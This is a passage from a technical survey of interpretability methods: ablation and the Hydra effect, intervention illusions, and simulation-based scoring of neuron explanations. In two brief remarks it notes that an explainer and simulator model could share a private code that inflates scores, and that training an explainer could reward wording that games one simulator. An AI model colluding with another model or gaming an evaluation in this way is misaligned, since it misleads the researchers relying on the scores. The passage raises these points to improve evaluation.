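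The researchers expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than the layer's direct effect alone, since ablation removes that direct contribution and may also break later computations. For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect, and the two measures were only weakly related except near the end of the model. To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical beast that grows new heads when it loses one. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was missing.

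Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, making up for about 70% of the loss. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate a middle layer's direct contribution by a factor of about three. Very early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because later layers depended on their output. These measurements cover whole layers, so they don't show how often single neurons have backups.

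It is surprising that a model learns to compensate for ablated components, since none are ablated in normal use. Wang and colleagues, who had found similar backup heads in GPT-2, suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla shows the effect and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor models with some redundancy.

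Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated unit were already counteracting it in the normal run. When researchers weaken the unit, that opposing effect weakens too, so the output partly recovers, usually without any repair.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by the gap between the logits for the right and wrong answers. They then varied the core's signal along a scale λ rather than simply deleting it. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has its activation on the other statement in the pair, and at λ = 0 its activation is halfway between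 the two.

Zero ablation can reverse or exaggerate a neuron's signal instead of removing it. The neuron from the first table, with activations of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, reaches λ = 0 at an activation of 4. On a true statement, zero ablation puts it at λ = −4, which reverses its signal and leaves its activation far below its value on any false statement. On a false statement, zero ablation puts it at λ = +4, which strengthens the signal for "false".

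For each later component r, the researchers then measured its contribution E to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means the component counteracts the core. Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±½ reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

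A straight line alone doesn't rule out a backup. In the toy model, if we lower the first neuron's activation t from 1 to 0, the backup adds 1 − t, which is also a straight line even though the backup adds nothing in the normal run. The stronger evidence is that many components already opposed the verdict in the normal run. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one neuron reduced the gap between right and wrong answers by 5.7 in that run and supported the right answer once the core's signal was sufficiently inverted.

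The evidence for standing opposition in these components is therefore good. But the study covers only one task, and all its components had truth or falsity words among the tokens they promoted or suppressed most. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the heads that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. We don't yet know whether the same account applies to the layers in Chinchilla.

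The study is directly relevant to labels because of the components it tested. Some neurons with clear truth words among their top tokens had no effect on the verdict in the normal run, and others pushed against it on both true and false statements. For example, a neuron that promotes "true" but fires more strongly on false statements works against the right answer in both cases.

### When an intervention creates the effect it finds

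Interventions can also make an idle unit look important. When the eraser follows the first toy neuron, the neuron has no total effect at any activation it can have, because the eraser subtracts whatever positive amount the neuron adds. But if we set the neuron's activation to −1, which its function f never produces, the stream becomes (−1, 1). The eraser responds only to positive values along that coordinate, so it doesn't cancel the −1. The probability of "coffee" on "kg" then falls from 14% to 6%, and the neuron appears to control drinks.

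Subtracting a multiple of a sparse-autoencoder feature can also push the model outside its normal operating range, because these features have no negative activations. Danilov and colleagues subtract twice a feature's highest observed activation, which always pushes the model outside that range. Their large coefficients make the effects easy to see, but some of them may not occur in normal use.

Even an interchange intervention, which inserts values copied from real texts, can produce a state that no text would. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output equals its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

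Suppose the input is 1, and we copy information from a run with input 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit altogether. The calculation has three steps:

1. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their components along v differ by 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v to the first state gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network now behaves exactly as if the input were 5. However, the difference between the two runs came from the disconnected unit, and the intervention fed it into the idle one. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1). The result therefore doesn't show that v carries the input to the output.

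An algorithm that searches a feed-forward layer for directions with a large effect can combine a direction that has no influence on the layer's output with one that the model normally leaves unused. Directions of the first kind are plentiful. In the smallest GPT-2, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no influence on its output. Makelov and colleagues report such a combination in GPT-2. The model's task was to predict the recipient in sentences where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. A direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task.

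Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first object to Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the rest still works. In the toy network, the third unit is the true carrier, with direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the true carrier fails the test.

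Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales the remainder to length 1, and they claim that this makes matters worse. In this network, however, the rescaled remainder moves the output all the way to 5, so the true carrier passes. The misleading direction v also passes, because its remainder points the same way, so the test doesn't distinguish the two with or without rescaling. Holding the second hidden unit at zero, its value on every input, does separate them, because copying along v then leaves the output at 1, while copying the third unit still gives 5.

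Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. For the feed-forward layers, the interventions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the intervention narrowed the gap between the two names' logits, and that gap can narrow without changing the answer. The objection weakens the real-world example considerably but doesn't affect the toy calculation.

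Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about the network because changing them changes the output. That is correct if a claim about causal role covers any change we can impose. But most people who label a unit mean only what it contributes when the model reads actual text, and the direction v contributes nothing then.

The same distinction applies to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that copying activations along a single direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights. So an edit can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by activating a normally unused pathway through a layer that never stored the tower's location. This would explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits work about as well in layers that don't seem to store the fact as in layers that do.

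## How does scoring by simulation work?

Inspecting top tokens, comparing them with trigger examples and designing a fair intervention all take a researcher's time for every unit. OpenAI wanted to label every neuron in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, so its researchers automated both the labelling and the testing. A sentence that correctly explains when a neuron fires should be enough to predict the neuron's activations on new text. A language model, called the simulator, makes these predictions from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

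### Writing the explanation

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, summarise how the labelling worked. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

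*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that showing GPT-4 more excerpts didn't noticeably raise the scores and that including excerpts with lower activations reduced them. The explanation is therefore based only on the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI could improve the scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

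### Getting a number from the simulator

The simulator was also GPT-4. Its prompt describes the activation scale and states that most activations will be 0. The prompt then gives a few worked examples for other neurons, the new explanation, and an excerpt in which the word "unknown" follows every token in place of an activation.

The simulator doesn't write an answer. Instead, the researchers look at the probabilities it gives to the possible entries in each slot, keep the 15 most likely entries, and discard any that aren't whole numbers from 0 to 10. If p(j) is the probability of the number j, the predicted activation is

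s = Σⱼ j·p(j) / Σⱼ p(j)

Suppose that after the token "tea" the simulator gives a probability of 50% to "8", 20% to "9", 10% to "10" and 20% to "unknown". Excluding "unknown" and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 80%, gives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The prediction is the average of the three numbers weighted by these probabilities, 8.5. The division is necessary because a model that has just read a column of "unknown" entries will give a high probability to another. In the worked examples, the column changes from "unknown" to real numbers partway through, so a number is plausible at any point.

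With this trick, a single pass through the simulator gives predictions for all 64 tokens. A slower version uses a separate prompt for each token. The simulator processes text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, so its prediction for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, just as the neuron's activation does.

The method needs access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues couldn't get these for GPT-4 and had to use a version of GPT-3.5. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) ran the same kind of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. The study also trained a scorer with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether each token in a text makes the unit fire, given the text and an explanation.

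### Turning predictions into a score

Suppose a neuron responds to food and drink, and one person has labelled it "drinks" and another "food and drink". The simulator uses each label separately to predict the neuron's activations on a short sentence.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "drinks" | Predicted from "food and drink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ordered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
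| tea | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sandwich | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.88 for "drinks" and 1 for "food and drink". The "food and drink" predictions score 1 even though they are a third too high, because correlation ignores scale. If the simulator predicted the same number for every token, the correlation would be undefined.

The researchers pool the tokens from all the scored excerpts and compute one correlation. The score therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts both which excerpts activate the neuron and which tokens within them do. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

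### Which excerpts to score

*Random-only* scoring uses five excerpts drawn at random. They represent ordinary text, but most neurons fire rarely, so the excerpts may contain no firings. If each token has an independent 1% chance of making a unit fire, the 320 tokens in five excerpts will include at least one firing about 96% of the time. At 0.1% the chance falls to 27%, and at 0.01% to 3%. Real firings tend to cluster within a text, which lowers these chances.

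If a unit doesn't fire in the sample, there is no firing for the explanation to predict. A sparse-autoencoder feature would have zero activation throughout, so the correlation between its real and simulated activations would be undefined. A GPT-2 neuron usually has small, varying activations even when it isn't firing noticeably, so its score would depend on how well the simulator predicted that variation.

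*Top-and-random* scoring, the more common method, adds five excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, different from the five that GPT-4 used to write the explanation. The scores vary less from sample to sample. However, they are biased because strong activations are far more common in the sample than in ordinary text, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give another reason for adding top excerpts. No short sentence will completely describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Adding the excerpts shows how well the method might work if researchers had better units to explain.

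The random half isn't always fully random. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the same procedure to features extracted from a model's activations. It kept random excerpts only if the feature's activation varied within them, which excluded every excerpt where the feature never activated.

Strong activations may account for only a small part of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in an image classifier to zero and measured how the classifier's predictions changed. The 2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 10% of its total effect. The proportion may differ in language models, but a sample that takes half its excerpts from the very strongest activations would still overrepresent this part of the neuron's behaviour.

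### How high the scores were

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of only about 0.15. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700. These counts are between 0.3% and 0.6% of all neurons. Scores were lower in later layers, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, they fell sharply as the model being explained got larger.

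Explanations written by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so a better explainer alone would probably not solve the problem. Many neurons may do something that no short sentence can describe. The simulator may also predict activations poorly from a good explanation, and Atkinson and Feucht report that even the best simulators fell short of human performance.

A score of 0.8 means only that one simulator, given the explanation, predicted the neuron's activations on about ten excerpts with a correlation of 0.8. The score could change with another simulator or other excerpts. Lee and colleagues selected neurons whose published explanations had scored above 0.35, had GPT-4 write new explanations with the original prompt, and scored them with GPT-3.5. The new explanations averaged 0.23. The drop was probably due in part to the weaker simulator and to the lack of the revisions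 that had improved the published explanations. Some decline was also to be expected because the selection favoured neurons whose first scores were high partly by chance.

The way the explainer's prompt presents the activations can also affect the score. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, replacing the long columns of activations with plain text and a list of the most active tokens raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the change made no significant difference. Some neurons may therefore score badly because the explainer couldn't interpret the activation data.

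The activations contained small errors because OpenAI had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the function that computes them. OpenAI announced this in August 2023, according to the code's documentation, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. In the smallest GPT-2, half of the activations were off by less than 0.009 and 99% by less than 0.084. These errors would hardly change the score of a neuron that fires strongly, but they matter more in texts where the activation is always close to zero.

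### Token lists under the same test

Anything that predicts an activation for each token can receive a correlation score, even if it isn't a sentence, so the researchers could compare GPT-4's explanations with simpler token-based descriptions.

A *token lookup table* records a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Its prediction for "tea" is always the average for "tea", whatever the surrounding text. No other prediction based only on the current token can correlate better with the real activation, at least on the kind of text used to build the table. The table's score is therefore an upper limit for any label that mentions only the current token.

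If an explanation scores higher than the table, it must describe something about the context. OpenAI used such comparisons to find less obvious neurons, including some that respond to similes. A low-scoring explanation next to a high-scoring table suggests that the neuron is simple but the explainer failed to describe it. The table has 50,257 entries, too many for a person to read, so OpenAI also had GPT-4 describe its top tokens and scored that description through the simulator.

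They also tried descriptions based on the neuron's weights. For a token t with embedding e_t, the documentation defines an input weight and an output weight:

input(t) = (g ∘ e_t)·k

output(t) = v·(g′ ∘ e_t)

Here k and v are the neuron's key and value, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector g holds the scale factors that the model learns for layer normalisation before the feed-forward block, and g′ holds those for layer normalisation before the output step. Apart from these factors, the two weights are the vocabulary projections of the key and the value that Dar and colleagues used a year earlier.

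The simulation score differs greatly between these two projections. If the stream contains only the current token's embedding, the activations of the toy neuron that fires on measures and promotes drinks equal its key projection, so predictions based on the key projection score 1. For each of the four tokens, the value projection is 1 minus the activation, so predictions based on the value projection score −1, the lowest possible score. A simulator that takes "drinks" as a description of when the neuron fires will therefore predict the reverse of its actual activation pattern.

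OpenAI also tested next-token explanations, which describe a neuron by the token that tends to follow its activations. Scoring them resembles the test in which Geva and colleagues compared a value's top token with the next word of an article. But the simulator isn't given the next token when it predicts the neuron's activation. For the explanation "fires before 'conditions'", it must estimate from the text so far whether "conditions" is likely to come next. The score therefore measures how well the explanation describes the contexts in which the neuron fires, and the explanation could score well even if the neuron doesn't promote "conditions".

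Newer versions of the method combine evidence about when a unit fires with evidence about how it affects the output. In May 2025, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of units, added a version that also shows the explainer the tokens whose logits a unit raises most. This may help the explainer find a more specific label. But if the label is scored by simulation, information about the output improves the score only if it also helps predict when the unit fires.

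### Putting the simulated activations into the model

*Ablation scoring* measures the same predictions by their effect on the model. The researchers run the model on a text three times: normally, with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and with all of them replaced by the neuron's average. The score, as Atkinson and Feucht give it, is

1 − D(simulated, normal) / D(average, normal)

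where D is the average difference between the next-token probabilities in two runs. The measure of difference, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. A perfect simulation scores 1. A simulation that disturbs the output as much as the constant average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Unlike correlation, ablation scoring requires predictions on the right scale, because later layers respond to the actual numbers. The value inserted into the model is c·s + d, where s is the simulated activation and c and d are constants for each neuron. OpenAI derived these constants from the correlation between the simulated and real activations. Oikarinen and Weng instead searched for the constants that gave the best ablation score on a separate set of images, which produced noticeably higher scores but took more computation.

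A wrong simulated activation lowers the correlation wherever it occurs, but it lowers the ablation score only if it changes the model's output. When a later layer erases everything a neuron writes, as in the toy model, both differences in the formula are zero, so the ablation score is undefined.

Oikarinen and Weng adapted ablation scoring to image classifiers by measuring the change in the model's loss (its error on the correct answer) instead of its probabilities. They tested three existing labelling methods and two versions of their own, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Across methods, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation.

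A short calculation suggests why. Suppose activations and errors are normally distributed, and each error changes the loss in proportion to its size. After rescaling, predictions with correlation r leave errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those from always predicting the average. The expected ablation score is therefore 1 − √(1 − r²), or about r²/2 when r is small.

| Method | Average correlation | Expected ablation score | Actual ablation score |
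|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from labels | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from a model | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

The match is very close for the two best methods. The others score higher than expected, perhaps because a few well-explained neurons raise the average ablation score more than they raise the average correlation. In the text version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence changes with the square of small errors, so the expected score is r². An average correlation of 0.15 would then correspond to an ablation score of about 0.02. This is consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's remark that most of OpenAI's explanations scored close to 0 when ablation scoring used random excerpts.

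Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and its relationship to the correlation score helps justify OpenAI's decision to rely mostly on correlation. But neither score tests what an explanation implies about the neuron's effect. If no later layer erased the toy neuron's output, a simulator that predicted its activations perfectly from the word "measures" would get an ablation score of 1, even though "measures" doesn't indicate that the neuron promotes drinks. The intervention shows how much errors in the predicted activations affect the model's output, but the label still describes only which inputs activate the neuron.

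Both scores also depend on the simulator understanding the explanation as a person would. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write explanations and to simulate activations, because a misunderstanding shared by the writer and simulator, or even a private code between them, could otherwise produce a high score. OpenAI used GPT-4 for both tasks but checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which makes a private code unlikely.

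### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a predicted activation for every token, which takes a lot of compute for a model with millions of sparse-autoencoder features. In 2024 Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI proposed tests that need less compute and treat the explanation as a classifier. In *detection*, a language model is given the explanation and several texts, and predicts which texts contain tokens that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

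EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has ten texts. The feature fires in five of them, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop". Of the other five, two contain "bus stop" and three don't contain "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" matches all five active texts and both "bus stop" texts, so it gets eight of the ten right. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" matches only the three "don't stop" texts, so it also gets eight right. Recall and precision distinguish the two explanations. The broad one has 100% recall and 71% precision, while the narrow one has 60% recall and 100% precision.

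The inactive texts determine how hard the test is. If the five inactive texts were picked at random from a large corpus, probably none would contain "stop", and the broad explanation would get a perfect score. A test of whether an explanation is too broad therefore needs inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

Fuzzing can catch labels that fit the text but are too vague to identify the token on which the feature fires. For example, "someone encourages another person to keep going" might pass detection, because it fits many texts with "don't stop". But the model would have trouble using it to tell a text with "stop" marked from one with "going" marked.

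Both tests reduce an activation to a yes-or-no answer, so they can't show whether an explanation fits strong activations better than weak ones. Zhang and Wang argue that a test should distinguish high activation from low, and they object to averaging the scores of all features equally. In the sparse autoencoders they examined, with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also systematically harder to interpret. The average score can therefore be high even when the explanations are poor for the features an analyst will encounter most often.

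### Training models to explain their own units

Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to explain units from their vectors, without trigger examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained explainers on some of the sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 1,550 others, 50 from each layer. The study computed simulation scores and also used a language model to grade how similar each new explanation was to an existing label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

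The existing labels had an average simulation score of only 0.43, so similarity to them is a questionable target. An explanation that improves on a label will differ from it, and may get a lower similarity score for that reason. The simulation score doesn't depend on similarity to the labels, and the trained explainers sometimes scored higher on it than the existing labels did.

Llama-3.1-8B and its variants explained Llama-3.1-8B's features better than other models did. A partial explanation is that a feature's vector uses the coordinates of the model it came from, which another model has to learn to translate. When the researchers first trained a projection to align the coordinates, the larger Llama-3.1-70B got better at explaining the smaller model's features. The advantage is therefore not necessarily evidence that a model has privileged knowledge of its own workings. A simulation score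 depends only on the sentence and the activations, so a model's explanations of its own features are scored the same way as any others.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses evaluation results as feedback to train the explainer, whereas earlier methods used them only to grade or filter explanations. The training is meant to produce descriptions that match a feature's actual activations rather than ones that merely read well. This makes the choice of simulator more important, because training could reward wording that suits one simulator rather than wording that fits the feature.

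In 2023, OpenAI optimised for the simulation score by changing the unit instead of the explanation. They started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 explain it. They then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contains directions whose activations a simulator can predict from a sentence, but the procedure selects them for being easy to describe, and the score doesn't show whether the model uses them.

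## How wrong can an explanation with a high simulation score be?

Most of OpenAI's explanations scored low, so a fair test of simulation scoring is limited to neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of 300 of these neurons, drawn at random, on new sentences chosen to reveal mistakes.

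### Sentences chosen to catch mistakes

They treated each explanation as the name of a set of phrases. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for phrases such as "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". An explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every phrase in the set and on no others.

The researchers tested this with two groups of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fitted the explanation. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed incorrect and ambiguous ones.

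On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations (precision), and 50% of the phrases on which they fired fitted the explanations (recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations contain real information about their neurons. But if someone used them to predict when a neuron fires, about a third of the predicted firings would not happen, and the predictions would miss half of the actual firings in the corpus.

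All 300 simulation scores in this group lay between 0.8 and 1. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better explanation, and there is no point in using simulation scores to choose among explanations that already score this high. The result doesn't show that an explanation scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.2, because a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation.

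The recall figure may be somewhat too harsh. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, but GPT-4 wrote its explanations from activations rounded to whole numbers between 0 and 10, so weak activations appeared as 0. Some of the unexplained firings may be too weak to matter much.

Some unexplained firings are not weak. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, issues or improvements. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron's activations had a similar distribution for both kinds of adjective. It probably responds to the size of a change, whether large or small. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with unexplained firings by hand, and in at least six, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. More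 often, the neuron also fired on a second group of phrases with a shared theme unrelated to the explanation.

An explanation can be both too broad and too narrow. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". When it failed to fire on a day of the week, that day didn't follow "on". GPT-4 had evidently noticed the most common kind of word in this position and overlooked the position.

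Many explanations are also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", could mean that the neuron ignores question marks or that it responds to them less. The score doesn't show which reading the simulator used. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, are usually less ambiguous, and they had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

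### Why ten excerpts rarely expose a broad explanation

Huang and colleagues point out that a badly wrong explanation can still get a perfect score under top-and-random sampling, which uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. They give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts, which is unlikely in a large corpus.

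Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts, and a neuron fires on 10 of them. The explanation fits those 10 and another 10 on which the neuron is silent, so its precision is 50%. Let both the activations and the predictions be 1 or 0. For an explanation that fits every firing, the correlation over the whole corpus is

r = √(P(1 − c)/(1 − p))

where P is the precision, p the share of texts on which the neuron fires, and c the share that the explanation fits. With P = 0.5, p = 0.001 and c = 0.002, the correlation is about 0.71.

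With five top texts and five random ones, the explanation predicts all five top texts correctly. Each random text has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 10 misleading ones, so the chance that none of the five is misleading is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. In that case, the predictions match the activations exactly and the correlation is 1. If one of the random texts is misleading, the correlation falls to 0.82, which is still above OpenAI's threshold for a good explanation.

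Much broader explanations can also get a perfect score:

| Silent texts that fit the explanation | Precision | Correlation over all 10,000 texts | Chance of a perfect score on five top and five random texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.71 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 59% |

An overly broad explanation can lower the simulation score, because the simulator must predict an activation for every token. If a neuron fires on "tea" and its explanation is "nouns", the simulator will wrongly predict firing on other nouns in the top excerpts, and the score will fall. The score mainly misses errors that appear only in other texts. For example, the top excerpts for a neuron that fires on "2000" will rarely also contain "2001", so an explanation that wrongly covers both can still score well.

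Explanations that are too narrow can get high scores in the same way. Suppose the neuron fires on 20 texts, and the explanation fits only the 10 with the strongest activations. If we again count every firing as 1, the correlation over the corpus is 0.71, because correlation treats activations and predictions symmetrically. The explanation fits all five top texts, so the sampled score is again perfect about 99.5% of the time. This may be why explanations that scored at least 0.8 missed half of the firings that Huang and colleagues found in their corpus.

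### Two sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can detect these two kinds of error. They took units with a correct or nearly correct label, damaged the label, and checked whether the score fell. In the *missing-labels test*, they made the label too narrow by randomly removing about half of the inputs it applied to. In the *extra-labels test*, they made the label too broad by adding random inputs until it applied to about twice as many.

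In one example, a neuron fires on pets. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses some pictures on which the neuron fires, and "animal" is too broad because it includes pictures on which the neuron doesn't fire. Recall still gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives "dog" a perfect score. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids both mistakes by dividing the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the label fits by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

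Each measure was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and in both tests it succeeded on a neuron if the score fell by more than 0.001. The size of the fall beyond that threshold didn't matter. To pass, a measure had to succeed on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, in experiments on vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC).

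Most of the others failed because neurons rarely fire. The explanation from the earlier example that fits 10 firing texts and 10 silent ones, out of 10,000, shows the problem:

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Explanation with 10 extra texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 1 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 |

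Accuracy hardly changes because the explanation is still right about the other 9,990 texts, nearly all of them unrelated to the neuron. AUC, the chance that a text on which the neuron fires gets a higher prediction than one on which it is silent (counting ties as half), also depends on the thousands of easy comparisons. F1, IoU and correlation leave out or give less weight to texts where the explanation correctly predicts that the neuron is silent.

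When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation over uniformly sampled inputs, it fell for 99.9% of neurons in the extra-labels experiments. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for only 60%. The formula was the same, so the sampling must explain the difference. If half of the inputs activate the neuron strongly, the score mostly measures whether the explanation fits strong activations, which is close to recall.

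Top-and-random correlation did better in the missing-labels test, where the score fell for 88% of real neurons and all simulated ones. But that test removes labels at random, including from the strongest activations. An explanation written from the strongest activations is more likely to miss the weaker ones, and top-and-random correlation would detect that omission much less often.

A second experiment used units with a known function, such as the last-layer neurons of an image classifier, which represent its output categories. The researchers scored every neuron-label pair and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking with AUPRC, which is 1 if all the correct pairs come first and near 0 for a random order. Uniformly sampled correlation was the best measure overall, with an average of 0.88, while top-and-random correlation averaged 0.66.

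Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that output neurons may be easier to label than those in the middle of a model. The top-and-random version also used only 50 inputs, 25 of each kind, so the small sample may explain part of the difference.

They suggest that researchers could keep sampling extra top inputs if they corrected for the bias. The natural correction is to weight each sampled text by the number of texts it represents. In the example with 10,000 texts, each of the five random texts would represent about 2,000. But weighting doesn't help when the sample contains none of the texts that the explanation gets wrong. The overbroad explanation would still score 1 in 99.5% of draws. In most of the others it would score about 0.06, because one misleading text would count as about 2,000 silent texts that fit the explanation. We would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including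 even one of the 10 misleading texts.

Testing a neuron on texts that fit its explanation, such as the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote, takes much less work. If a neuron doesn't fire on half of what its explanation covers, the chance that it fires on all 20 representative phrases is about one in a million. But generated sentences can't reveal what the explanation leaves out, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision on generated text with recall on existing text, as in the test that produced the F1 of 0.56.

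Random excerpts at least represent ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its evaluation with only random excerpts, and the scores were significantly lower than with top-and-random sampling. The learned features still scored higher than the units they were compared with, especially in early layers, so even an inflated score can support a comparison between methods.

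### Scores from equal numbers of active and silent texts

The newer detection scores have a similar weakness. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) tests transformers in which few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each neuron, then uses it to classify 10 texts on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is inactive. Average accuracy was 0.866 for the main sparse model and 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

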